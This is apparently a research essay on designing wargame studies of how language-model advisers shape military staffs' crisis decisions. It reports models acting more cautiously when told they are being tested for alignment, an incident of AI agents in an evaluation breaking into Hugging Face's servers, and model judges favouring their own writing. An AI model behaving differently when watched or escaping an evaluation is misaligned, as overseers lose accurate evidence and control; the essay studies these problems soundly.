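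An explicit objective may push a model the other way. League and Dawson placed two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a long-standing border dispute and ran three versions of the game. In the first, both sides set their own aims, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

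League and Dawson's game differed from Payne's in at least two ways: the first two variants did not specify the players' goals, and players described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson do not know which difference led to the restraint they saw, and they say that their few runs of each variant cannot establish the cause. To find out, they propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying the source of the goals and the form of the moves separately.

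Leaders tell their staffs what they want, so any crisis adviser will be given an objective. The same model could make quite different recommendations if told to "restore our rights in the strait" than if told to "end the incident without further deaths." Even guidance that mentions restraint can have unexpected effects. Lamparth and colleagues found that including the president's three priorities, the last of which was to avoid escalation, made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels and GPT-4 less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire. Every staff should therefore receive identical written guidance from the leader, and researchers should test several wordings on the model before the exercise.

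Researchers can cheaply isolate the effect of one factor by fixing everything else. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model advises the only nuclear-armed side in a contest over a fictional resource. The researchers wrote the first nine rounds of escalation themselves, and the model decided only the tenth. Since only the language of the prompt changed, any systematic difference in the model's decisions must have come from the language. The same method could test the effect of a leader's guidance or a change in sampling temperature. It would also be useful before a multinational study in which some officers question the adviser in French and others in English.

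Finally, the leader may or may not see the model's output directly. If only the staff sees it, officers can correct a mistake or leave out a useful warning before the advice reaches the leader. If the leader sees it too, staff who disagree with the model have to explain why. A first study should give only the staff access, because a leader who consults the model privately could overrule the staff for reasons the researchers would miss. A later arm could give the leader direct access.

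### A model that can tell it is being tested

Even a carefully configured adviser may behave differently in a study than in a crisis. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for five factors: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model judged every scenario ten times, then ten more times with one extra sentence at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

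The sentence reduced average willingness from 20.72 to 7.29, a drop of 13.43 points (95% confidence interval 10.65 to 16.20). All 20 models became less willing, but by very different amounts. Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped by 5.41 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.83 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. On a scale that adjusts for the lower scores, the sentence reduced the weight the models gave to success and domestic support but did not clearly increase the average weight they gave to civilian victims. Chupilkin therefore describes the change as suppressing reasons for war rather than increasing concern about all its costs.

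A staff study could be falsely reassuring if the model is more cautious when it recognises a test. Suppose staffs escalate in 20% of crises without the model. With it, they follow its advice half the time and otherwise decide as they would have alone. If the model recommends escalation in 20% of cases when it recognises a test, the study will find no effect. If it recommends escalation in 60% of real crises, the true escalation rate with the model will be 40%. The study could also overstate the risk if the model recognises a game and recommends bolder action because nobody can get hurt.

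Chupilkin used an unusually blunt sentence in a very simple task, so the results do not show whether subtler signs of a test affect models, and a wargame has many of these. Armed forces often mark exercise messages as exercises so that nobody mistakes them for real ones. The software could remove these markings from the model's copy of the documents and keep them on the officers' copy. Officers should also write to the model as they would at work, since a question that begins "in this game" would reveal the test. The system must be closed to the outside world so that a model that responds as if the crisis were real cannot contact anyone.

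No disguise will be perfect, so researchers should measure how much the disguise affects the model's recommendations. Before the exercise, they can give the model the same briefing many times with a statement that this is a test and many times without it, then compare the recommendations. If the recommendations hardly differ, the disguise matters less. If they differ a lot, the study could use both versions in separate arms, or at least report how much the result depends on the model's behaviour under test. None of this requires deceiving the officers, who would know throughout that they were in an exercise.

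### Time pressure as something to assign

A tool as fast as those in the DASH trials can give a staff more time to check the advice, or lead the staff's commander to demand an answer sooner. A study with only one deadline could not show how these two situations differ.

A better design randomly assigns the model to some staffs and not others, and randomly gives each staff a long deadline in some scenarios and a short one in others. Suppose that, with 60 minutes, unassisted staffs escalate in 20% of crises and assisted staffs in 18%. With 20 minutes, the rates are 30% and 35%. If a ministry introduced the model and kept its 60-minute deadline, its escalation rate would fall by two percentage points. If it instead used the model as a reason to cut the deadline to 20 minutes, the rate would rise from 20% to 35%. Varying the deadline within each staff requires fewer officers than using a separate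 group for every combination, but the order of the deadlines should also be random.

The evidence on how time pressure affects reliance on machine advice is mixed. *Offloading Score* (2026), a study of people who wrote software with AI tools, cites seven papers to support the claim that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. It gave 20 people one hour and another 20 four hours, but it used that claim to check a new measure of reliance, so its results are weak independent evidence for the claim. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, measured how far people moved from their own estimates towards the AI's. On a scale where 0 normally means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, the average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

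By contrast, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, describes earlier research in which people were more likely to drop their first decision for the AI's recommendation when they had more time. They may have needed the extra time to understand why the advice differed from their own view. In a military staff, a short deadline could lead officers to copy the model's first answer or not use the model at all. The same article cites an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, if they saw the advice before making a first judgment. A study should therefore say whether staffs must record their own view before consulting the model.

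A deadline can also change what the model recommends. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2's median peak on the escalation ladder was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, though the scenarios also differed. Researchers should test the adviser under both deadline conditions and distinguish changes in its advice from changes in the officers' willingness to follow it.

Realistic stakes are harder to create than realistic deadlines. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who faced higher stakes deferred to wrong AI advice more often, although the difference was not statistically significant. If military staffs behave similarly, a low-stakes exercise could lead researchers to underestimate automation bias. Researchers cannot recreate the fear of starting a war, but they can put participants' professional reputations at risk by having each staff defend its recommendation to a senior officer.

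### Who should play the opponent?

The adversary can be a team of people, a language model or a script. Human opponents bring professional beliefs and attitudes to risk, which War on the Rocks describes as a large part of a wargame's data. Cohen adds that people also bring grudges and favourites, and forget things. She argues that models do not reproduce these habits, and that they know too much for a professional game, since even the best-informed specialist draws on less knowledge. Staff who have practised only against a consistent opponent might be unprepared for a minister who takes offence.

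The Arctic game partly supports this objection. A model played Russia in a crisis that began when a Russian drilling platform anchored inside Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude and staged media footage. The attachés recognised this mixture of pressure and deniability as typical of Russia, but outside specialists found the model too logical and measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat or used a personal channel between heads of state. It also escalated in small steps, whereas Russia has sometimes swung between restraint and sudden, disproportionate action.

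Part of this caution came from the institute's instructions, which included a penalty for escalation and little about Putin's temperament, so the game does not rule out a model playing a volatile leader. It also used ChatGPT 4.0, an old model by late 2026. A newer model with a detailed profile might do better, but the researchers would need to check its behaviour with specialists before using it.

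The model also made factual mistakes. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with the 1974 SOLAS Convention on safety at sea, which, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, provides for no such zones. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, although Russia does not export any to Poland. The game's organiser checked the model's moves for obvious errors, but these got through. In a staff study, each such mistake would become an unplanned false report, and some staffs would receive more of them than others.

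People can misrepresent an adversary too. In the institute's earlier Taiwan Strait game, Americans played China, and NSI acknowledges that the players may have assumed Chinese leaders would think as they did. Using several human teams would average out some individual quirks, but not an assumption all the teams share. League and Dawson make the same point about repeated runs of one model.

If a model plays the opponent, it should not be the same model as the adviser. Two copies would probably interpret the crisis in similar ways, so the adviser might predict its opponent better than it could predict a real government. The study would then exaggerate the value of the adviser's forecasts.

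For the main experiment, the best opponent is a script written with regional specialists. Every staff then faces the same opponent, which makes it easier to attribute a difference between assisted and unassisted staffs to the adviser. A smaller set of games could then test whether the adviser has a similar effect against experienced human players, who argue back, make mistakes and change their minds.

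### What realism costs

A fully realistic crisis would change with every decision the staff made. But if the first decisions of 82 assisted staffs led to four different situations, only about 20 of those staffs on average would face each situation at the second decision. Comparing them with the unassisted staffs in the same situation would also be unfair, because the adviser may have affected which staffs got there. The two groups would no longer be equivalent, even though the original assignment was random.

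The European Leadership Network explains that experimental wargames simplify play to isolate one factor, such as whether an AI adviser is present, which allows dozens or even hundreds more repetitions than a traditional game. The simplification may also let players notice how little their decisions matter. Lamparth and colleagues accepted this risk when they had the president use the AI weapon regardless of each team's advice. This was at least believable, since presidents do overrule their advisers. A staff study can do the same, as long as every staff receives an identical explanation.

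### A half-day example

The following schedule applies these choices to a fictional collision at sea. A frigate from Averne has struck a coast guard cutter from Kestria in waters both countries claim. Averne's prime minister needs advice from a staff of five: a chief of staff, an operations officer, an intelligence officer, a legal adviser and a foreign ministry official. Every staff gets the same injects and access to the same folder, but only the assisted staffs have a model that can read it.

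| Time | Inject or task | Who receives it | In the folder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | Background papers, standing orders and the prime minister's written guidance | Whole staff | Yes |
| 09:00 | The frigate reports a collision at 08:40; six Kestrian sailors are missing | Operations officer | Yes |
| 09:10 | Kestria claims that the frigate rammed its cutter deliberately | Foreign ministry official | Yes |
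| 09:20 | False report: two Kestrian missile boats have left port and are heading for the frigate | Intelligence officer | Yes |
| 09:30 | A port agent phones to say that both boats were still in port at 09:25 | Operations officer | No |
| 09:40 | An ally offers to carry a private message to Kestria and asks Averne to wait | Foreign ministry official | Yes |
| 10:00 or 10:40 | **First decision:** what should the frigate do, and what should Averne tell Kestria? | Whole staff | – |
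| 10:45 | The prime minister keeps the frigate in place; a Kestrian aircraft flies low over it | Whole staff | Yes |
| 10:55 | The frigate's 40-page steering log arrives; one entry suggests that it turned too late | Legal adviser | Yes |
| 11:05 | The intelligence agency phones to withdraw the missile boat report | Intelligence officer | No |
| 11:15 | The prime minister's office phones to ask why there is no new proposal | Chief of staff | No |
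| 11:35 or 12:15 | **Second decision:** should Averne change the frigate's orders or its message to Kestria? | Whole staff | – |
| 12:20 | Debrief | Whole staff | – |

Each staff has one short deadline, 20 minutes after the last inject, and one long deadline, 60 minutes after it. A random half of the assisted staffs and a random half of the unassisted staffs have the short deadline first, and the rest have the long one first. Staffs that finish early answer individual questionnaires and cannot change their recommendations. At either decision, a staff may recommend keeping the present orders. After the first decision, the prime minister keeps the frigate in place whatever the staff has advised, and tells every staff that she wants more information before moving it. The frigate is still undamaged at 10:45, so staffs that recommended waiting have not seen that advice lead to harm.

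The false report tests whether the model's advice leads a staff to overlook what one of its officers knows. The model can read about the missile boats but not about the port agent's call. If someone asks it for options at 09:35, its answer may well assume an approaching attack. The operations officer can prevent this by telling the others about the call or typing it into the model. Unassisted staffs have to resolve the same contradiction, so the researchers can compare how often each group prepares for an attack that isn't coming. After 11:05, the original report remains in the folder even though the agency has withdrawn it. An assisted staff that has the correct picture at 11:10 could therefore be misled again if it asks the model for a fresh summary at 11:20.

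The steering log gives the model a chance to help. With the shorter deadline, the legal adviser has 40 minutes to read 40 pages and help prepare the recommendation, and may miss the entry that puts the frigate at fault. The model could find it in seconds. A staff that knows about it might recommend an apology or a joint inquiry instead of a warning. Without such an inject, the schedule would be biased against the model. For the same reason, a second scenario should reverse the false report, so that the phone call is mistaken and the folder contains the correction. Otherwise, officers would soon learn to trust the phone over the model.

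## What should be measured, and who should judge it?

At the end of the half-day exercise, the researchers have two written recommendations from each Averne staff, a log of what the officers opened and asked, and notes from the debrief. From these they can measure what the staff recommended (the outcome), how good the recommendation was given what the staff could have known (quality), and how the staff arrived at it (process). No single number can cover all three, because a model adviser might help a staff find the crucial entry in the steering log but also make it more likely to recommend a warning shot and cut short the debate that would have revealed the risk.

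### How far a recommendation escalates

Whoever builds an escalation scale has to judge how far apart to space its numbers. Rivera's weights jump from 12 for non-violent escalation to 28 for violent escalation. The adviser in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* instead chooses from levels of pressure numbered 0 to 10 in equal steps. Levels 0 to 5 are diplomatic and economic, levels 6 to 8 are conventional military operations, level 9 is publicly arming nuclear weapons, and level 10 is launching them. Going from 5 to 6 begins military operations, while going from 7 to 8 only intensifies them, but each adds one point. The equal spacing does little harm in that experiment, which mainly tests whether the model launches, but it would matter in a study that compared average scores.

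The choice of weights can even determine which arm looks more dangerous. In the hypothetical results below, 70% of unassisted staffs keep the status quo and 30% recommend non-violent escalation, while 85% of assisted staffs keep the status quo and 15% recommend violent escalation.

| Measure | Unassisted staffs | Assisted staffs |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with Rivera's weights | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Average score with six evenly spaced classes (1 to 6) | 2.6 | 2.45 |
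| Share recommending any escalation | 30% | 15% |
| Share recommending violent escalation | 0% | 15% |

Rivera's weights make the adviser look harmful, and evenly spaced weights make it look helpful. Neither weighting is wrong, because nobody knows how many trade embargoes equal one missile strike. The bottom two rows need no weights and are more informative. They show that the adviser made escalation rarer but more violent. A study should report the share of staffs at or above each class and name one of those thresholds in advance as its main outcome.

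Adding up actions could also raise assisted staffs' scores without any step being more severe, since these staffs may list more actions simply because the model drafts them quickly. Researchers can avoid this by classifying each recommendation by its most severe step.

Whether an action counts as escalation also depends on the crisis. Withdrawing the frigate could enrage Kestria by leaving its six missing sailors in the water, even though most lists would count withdrawal as de-escalation. Former diplomats and naval officers should therefore rate the likely responses for each scenario before any staff plays it.

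### When restraint is a mistake

A low escalation score does not show that an adviser is good, because an adviser that always urged calm would do well in one scenario and badly in another. In the Averne scenario, the missile boats are still in port, so preparing to fire on them is an error. In the reversed scenario, the boats are approaching, and a staff that leaves the frigate unready puts its crew at risk.

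Specialists can set an acceptable range of responses for each scenario in advance, and researchers can then count the recommendations that fall above or below it. An adviser might cut overreactions from 30% to 20% but raise underreactions from 10% to 25%. Average escalation would probably fall, even though the share of recommendations outside the range would rise from 40% to 45%.

Feasibility is the easiest part of a plan's quality to check, and the DASH viability scores measured only that. Judges also need the prime minister's written guidance to assess whether a plan fits her intent, since a feasible plan may sacrifice her first priority to her third. They should see only what the staff could have known at the time. Otherwise they may reward a reckless plan because the adversary happened to back down.

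Estimates of the opponent can be scored more exactly. At each decision, every staff could give the probability that statements such as "both missile boats are at sea" are true. The master list of injects shows whether each statement is true. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. If the boats are in port, an estimate of 90% scores 0.81 and an estimate of 20% scores 0.04.

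Calibration means, for example, that about 70% of the statements to which staffs give a probability of 70% turn out to be true. Testing it takes many different statements, because even a hundred staffs judging one false report are all judging the same fact. Forecasts of Kestria's next move need even more caution, because in a scripted game a good score would partly reflect success at guessing what the scriptwriters had in mind.

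### How the staff reached its decision

Speed and the number of options a staff produces are the easiest process measures to collect, but they are poor substitutes for quality. A staff may be the fastest because it copied the model's first answer, or have the most options because it pasted in the model's whole list, so both measures can improve as automation bias gets worse.

Researchers can take other measurements from the same records. A coder can group options by what they would do, so that five ways of firing a warning shot count as one. To find errors of omission, the coder can also check whether the list includes options that specialists identified beforehand, such as sending a private message through the ally. Recordings of the session can show how many minutes the staff spent looking for flaws in the option it chose.

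Researchers can measure dissent by having each officer privately write down a preferred course of action before the staff discusses the crisis and again afterwards. If three of five officers first prefer to wait and all five later back a warning shot, researchers may be able to tell from the log what changed the three officers' minds. Officers in every arm should do this, since writing down a view may make people stick to it.

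Studies could also track what happens to doubts as advice moves towards the leader. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the term "qualification attrition" for the loss of assumptions, uncertainty, dissent or conditions that matter to a decision. This can happen even when everyone who passes on the advice is competent. In the paper's example, an analysis finds with moderate confidence that option A is best if demand stays high and a certain supplier remains available. By the time the finding reaches the executive, it has become "analysis identifies Option A as optimal".

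Researchers can mark, say, eight important caveats in the Averne documents and trace each through the model's summary, the staff's notes and the briefing for the prime minister. A caveat missing from the summary suggests a problem with the model, and one that an officer deleted suggests a problem with the staff's habits. Unassisted staffs lose caveats too, and the research paper notes that the process predates AI, so only the difference between the assisted and unassisted arms shows the model's effect.

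Staffs may also lose track of where a claim came from. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) describes a scenario in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to propose an urgent response. An officer who sees all three products may take them for independent confirmation. Asking each staff how many separate sources support its main claims would show how often this happens.

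### Planting errors and good advice

Researchers can measure whether officers catch a mistake only if they know where the mistake is. The experiments with individuals did this by controlling every message. But staffs ask a live model different questions, so some might never see a planted error. The adviser could instead send every assisted staff the same written assessment at a fixed time. In the Averne scenario, the assessment could state that the frigate may fire warning shots without further approval. The standing orders in the folder forbid this, so a careful officer could find the contradiction. The researchers also have to decide in advance how the model will respond to a challenge. For instance, it could defend the claim until someone quotes the orders.

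A test that contains only errors would reward officers who reject everything, so it should include correct advice too. Suppose staffs from one training course reject 80% of planted errors and 60% of correct advice, while staffs from another reject 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct advice. The first group does better on errors alone, but if nine in ten of the model's claims are correct, it handles 44 claims out of 100 properly and the second group handles 87.

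Signal detection theory expresses the ability to tell good advice from bad as

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of errors that staffs reject, *F* is the share of correct advice that they reject, and *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The first group scores about 0.6 and the second about 1.5, while a group that rejected good and bad advice equally often would score zero.

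The correct advice has to be as surprising as the errors, because we learn nothing when officers accept what they already believe. A good example is the log entry that puts Averne's own frigate at fault. A pilot with unassisted staffs would show which true statements officers tend to doubt. Errors should also be rare, because the study should measure how officers treat an adviser that a ministry might buy, and no ministry would buy one that was wrong half the time.

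People who notice an error may not report it. A legal adviser might see that a plan calls for warning shots, which the standing orders forbid, and say nothing because the chief of staff likes the plan. The researchers should record whether anyone checked the false claim, whether anyone spoke up, and whether the claim reached the prime minister.

False information planted for an exercise must also not be mistaken for real information outside it. According to Eurasia Review, a recorded missile-attack scenario went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of North American Aerospace Defense Command on 9 November 1979, and air-defence aircraft took off. Built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes. The article recommends lasting labels on exercise material and trials that deliberately introduce faults. If a study hides exercise markings from its model, it should automatically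 add them back to everything the model writes.

### The same question, different advice

Even without planted errors, two staffs that ask the same question may receive different advice. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested this with five models that answered in their own words. Each model's answers to the same question differed far more than rewording alone would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most. All five ran at a temperature of 1.0, their suppliers' default.

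Answers varied less when the prompt asked for a response to a specific incident than when it described the crisis in general. The researchers attribute this to an incident leaving fewer reasonable decisions open. If so, an adviser may be least predictable at the start of a crisis, when the staff is still working out what is happening. The models tested are old, but *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also cites work in which models changed their decisions when researchers reworded a crisis prompt or ran it again.

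A study therefore needs a log of every exchange, including the model's version and settings and the documents it could read at the time. Researchers can then rerun each important query many times from the same point in the conversation. For example, a staff might recommend a strike after the model advised one, but the model might advise a strike in only 3 of 20 reruns. The staff would then have received unusual advice, although with so few reruns the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Also rerunning the query in neutral words would show whether the officer's phrasing had prompted the answer.

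Lowering the temperature would probably make the advice more uniform, but that doesn't justify departing from the settings the ministry intends to use. A lower temperature could also give every staff the same wrong advice.

### Who decides what counts as good?

Someone still has to classify the recommendations and rate their quality. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) recounts how wargamers have argued about such rulings for two centuries. In the 1820s, umpires of the Prussian game Kriegsspiel settled moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. The US Naval War College's handbook calls the first approach rigid adjudication and the second free adjudication. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result that the lead adjudicator can change.

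Free adjudication lets experts rule on moves that the rules don't cover, but it also lets their prejudices affect the outcome. An umpire who thinks blockades always fail will make them fail, and the players will learn to avoid them. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist whom Epstein quotes, calls the adjudicator the dominant player for this reason. A fixed script prevents umpires from steering the Averne game while it is under way, but the judges who rate the recommendations afterwards can still be biased.

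The judges should not know which staffs had the model. Model-written text often has recognisable headings, phrases and length, so removing the labels is not enough. A research assistant who does not know the purpose of the study could copy every recommendation into the same short form, with fields for the frigate's orders, the message to Kestria and the conditions for changing course. Because the form may leave out caveats, a separate coder can count them in the original papers. The judges should also guess which arm each recommendation came from. If a judge guesses right for 61 or more of 100 recommendations, half from each arm, the blinding has probably failed.

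People should make the ratings that decide the main result. Using another language model as the judge would be cheaper, but it could favour the assisted staffs. Epstein reviews research which found that model judges tend to prefer longer answers and their own writing, and that this second preference is stronger in models that recognise their own writing better.

At least two judges should rate each recommendation independently, but percent agreement can overstate how consistent they are. Two judges who each call 90% of plans feasible will agree on about 82% of them even if they rate at random. The statistic kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If these judges agree on 85% of plans, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

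Judges can agree closely and still be wrong. On one question in a medical benchmark that Epstein built, eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer, and an AI auditor agreed with them even though the source document contradicted it. Officers who learned the same doctrine at the same college could similarly agree on a wrong answer, so a panel should include diplomats and officers from different services.

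### How much do rulings move?

Epstein's October 2026 preprint measures how much the method of adjudication matters when the judges are language models. It uses 378 player actions from nine scripted games about the aftermath of a July 2026 attack in which AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face's servers. For every action, the player states the odds of success and lists arguments for and against. The adjudicator turns these into a target for a 20-sided die roll, sometimes with a bonus or penalty. Epstein kept the actions and the die rolls fixed and changed only the adjudicator.

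Under the rigid method, a formula converts the player's odds into a target for the die roll, so 60% becomes a target of 9. The semi-rigid method lets a model adjust the rulebook's result within limits if it gives a reason. Under the free method, the model sets the target itself. A fourth method takes the median view of four models from different companies. In one case, the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Under the free method, Gemini 3.1 Pro set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

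Epstein then had two of the models rule on the same actions again. Claude Opus 5 changed 2.9% of its outcomes under the semi-rigid method and 15.9% under the free method, while Gemini changed 6.1% and 13.5%. Epstein acknowledges that some of this difference between methods was predictable, because a judge that starts from a rulebook number has less room to vary. Replacing one model with the other changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same model, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference.

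Totals hid most of the changes. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. A conclusion that depended on 15 rulings changed every time a model judged again, while one that depended on 190 changed in a single game, in one of the four repeats.

The experiment cannot show which rulings were right, because it had no correct answers or human judges to compare them with. Human judges may be more or less changeable than these models. A planned blind check by two wargamers has not yet taken place. The paper discloses that Epstein runs a wargaming consultancy that could profit from wider use of these methods.

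The result is still a good reason to write a detailed scoring guide for a staff study and to have each judge rate some recommendations twice. If a judge's two ratings disagreed as often as Opus's free rulings did, and the mistakes were random, a real difference of 20 points between the arms would be measured as about 16.5. At the rate for Opus's semi-rigid rulings, it would be measured as 19.4. The guide should state exactly when a judge may depart from it. When both models were told to adjust the rulebook's target where the argument justified it, Gemini kept the target in 92.9% of rulings and Opus in 16.4%.

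Researchers who use a model to check the human ratings should choose cases for human review at random, which is safer than relying on the model to pick out the doubtful ones. The panel's members could answer "not sure" but never did in 1,511 rulings, and the panel's reversals were no more common in cases where its members disagreed widely.

### Does a staff study need a safety case?

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, a paper with Riedl, argues that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and auditable means that outsiders can check it. The paper's main concern is that a model's words can determine both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. It identifies five ways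 such games can fail, which would take roughly these forms in a crisis exercise:

- **Decision laundering:** officials present a choice that a model or its designers made as the neutral finding of a game, so nobody has to answer for it.
- **Adjudication opacity:** nobody can reconstruct why one move succeeded and another failed.
- **Role collapse:** a model that plays several parts gives them all much the same voice, as in the "farcical harmony" of Lamparth's simulated teams.
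- **Escalation through adjudication:** the umpire's account of events makes the crisis worse than the players' moves did, for instance by turning a warning shot into a sinking.
- **Failure of strategic imagination:** the game produces only familiar possibilities, and planners conclude that no others exist.

The danger is much smaller in a staff study with a fixed script and human judges. Officers decide what to attempt and the script determines what happens, so the model cannot escalate the crisis through adjudication. The model could escalate it if researchers let it play Kestria or rule on moves. Role collapse matters mainly if one model is both adviser and opponent. Decision laundering and failures of imagination remain serious, since a staff can pass off the model's choice as its own or overlook an option the model never listed.

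Taken literally, the demand would still cover a staff study, because its staffs consult a language model. The demand would then be circular. A ministry would need a safety case before it could use the study to decide whether to adopt an adviser, but a convincing safety case would need evidence of how staffs behave with the adviser. However, Matlin also argues that the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test models that influence decisions, and a staff study does something very similar with people in the loop.

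It matters which conclusions officials draw from the game. If staffs using the adviser miss a planted error in 40% of cases, that is evidence about the adviser and the staffs, but if Kestria backs down after a warning shot, that is evidence only about the script. Passing a stress test is weaker evidence than failing one, because an adviser that did no visible harm in two scenarios could still fail in a third.

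The demand for an audit is sound, but it should cover human umpires too. A 2004 report by CNA, an American research organisation, on wargame failures warned that umpires may break a game's rules because they lose track of their own assumptions, and recommended writing down the major ones. For a staff study, a usable audit file would contain the script, the scoring guide, the planted items, the complete model logs and every judge's ratings from before any discussion. An outside reviewer could then rescore a sample and check whether the main result holds.

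## Who could run such studies, given classification and limits on access?

A staff study needs officers to take part, the model that armed forces actually use, and people with the security clearances to work with both. For outsiders to trust the result, the researchers must also be independent of the office that bought the model and free to publish unfavourable results. No organisation has all five, and the table shows what each kind of organisation typically has.

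| Candidate | Officers as players | Deployed model | Cleared staff | Independence from the programme | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service battle laboratory | Yes, in small numbers | Yes, or a prototype | Yes | Little | After official review |
| Staff college | Yes, by the hundred | Usually the unclassified version | Some | Fair | Fair, after review |
| Government-funded research centre | By arrangement | By arrangement | Yes | Fair | After the sponsor's review |
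| University | Volunteers, many of them retired | No | Few | High | High |
| Government AI testing institute | No | The developer's version | Some | High | Partial |
| Allied defence laboratory | Yes, its own country's | Its own country's | Yes | High for foreign tools, low for its own | After official review |
| AI developer | No | Yes, but often without the customer's settings | Some | None | High, but selective |

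### What each candidate can offer

A battle laboratory can bring serving crews, software companies and measuring equipment together for two weeks, as the Air Force did for DASH. But its organisers often have a stake in the tools' success. According to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*, the service's Advanced Battle Management System team led DASH 2 alongside a human-performance research wing, another Air Force command and the host squadron. The 97% figure from DASH 3 may be right, but nobody outside the project can check it. It came from Ohlund, who leads that team and, according to Henley, oversees capability development.

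Staff colleges have the most players. The resident course at the US Army Command and General Staff College takes roughly a thousand officers a year, mostly majors. A two-arm study in which each staff plays two scenarios needs about 540 players, so one large college could supply enough within a year. Faculty members at the Army and Marine colleges have also been willing to publish awkward findings, such as that students lost interest in the model. But classmates have learned the same doctrine from the same teachers, and an instructor who has spent a year promoting a tool may find it hard to judge that tool impartially.

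Government-funded research centres, such as RAND and CNA in the United States, have clearances and some independence from the agencies that buy military systems. US procurement rules give them access to government and company data that ordinary contractors don't get, and in return require them to be objective and free of conflicts of interest. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), which drew on a wargame about autonomous systems in a crisis, shows that such centres can publish research on escalation openly. They still depend on government sponsors for much of their income.

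Universities are freer to publish, and academic researchers ran the 115-team cyberattack game. But they rarely have access to the deployed model, and some of their best-known crisis games had no human players. According to The Jerusalem Post, Payne, of King's College London, warned that relying on models even as "neutral" consultants could bring their escalation bias into human deliberations, but his games couldn't test this because they had no human players.

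Government AI testing institutes know how to examine models and are independent of defence programmes. Britain's AI Security Institute has also worked with human participants, including in large experiments on how language models change people's political views. In the United States, OpenAI supports federal testing of advanced models, possibly by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such an institute could check that the model used as the adviser in a study is the version the researchers say it is, but the armed forces would have to provide officers as participants.

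Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory runs wargames for the Ministry of Defence and commissioned a public report on AI in wargaming from the Alan Turing Institute in 2023. If the United States agreed to share a tool, an allied laboratory like this could test it independently of the American office that bought it.

AI developers know their models best, but they also have the strongest interest in a favorable result. They can still contribute if someone else controls the study. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, let specialists from the US nuclear weapons agency test its models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. It later published headline accuracy figures for a filter it had built with the agency.

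The most promising arrangement is a partnership in which a staff college supplies the officers, and a university or research centre designs the study, holds the data and publishes the results. A battle laboratory would host any sessions that need the deployed tool. The developer would supply a fixed version of its model and answer technical questions, but would have no right to approve the findings.

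### Which models can defence staffs use?

American staffs can now choose among models for unclassified work. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offered Google's Gemini to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. The military version of ChatGPT is meant for document-heavy work on planning, policy, logistics and administration, which is similar to much of what a staff does.

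*Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), lists eight companies for classified work: SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the developer of Grok), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The May 2026 agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret information, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official term for more sensitive networks. They do not show which models staffs use every day. Some of the companies mainly supply chips or cloud computing, and Breaking Defense reported at the time that some were still finalising their contracts.

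| Where | Information handled | Models or suppliers named in public |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil (Impact Level 5) | Sensitive but unclassified | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok |
| Maven Smart System | Targeting and command | ChatGPT and Grok, in place of Claude |
| Impact Level 6 and 7 networks | Secret and above | Eight companies with agreements |

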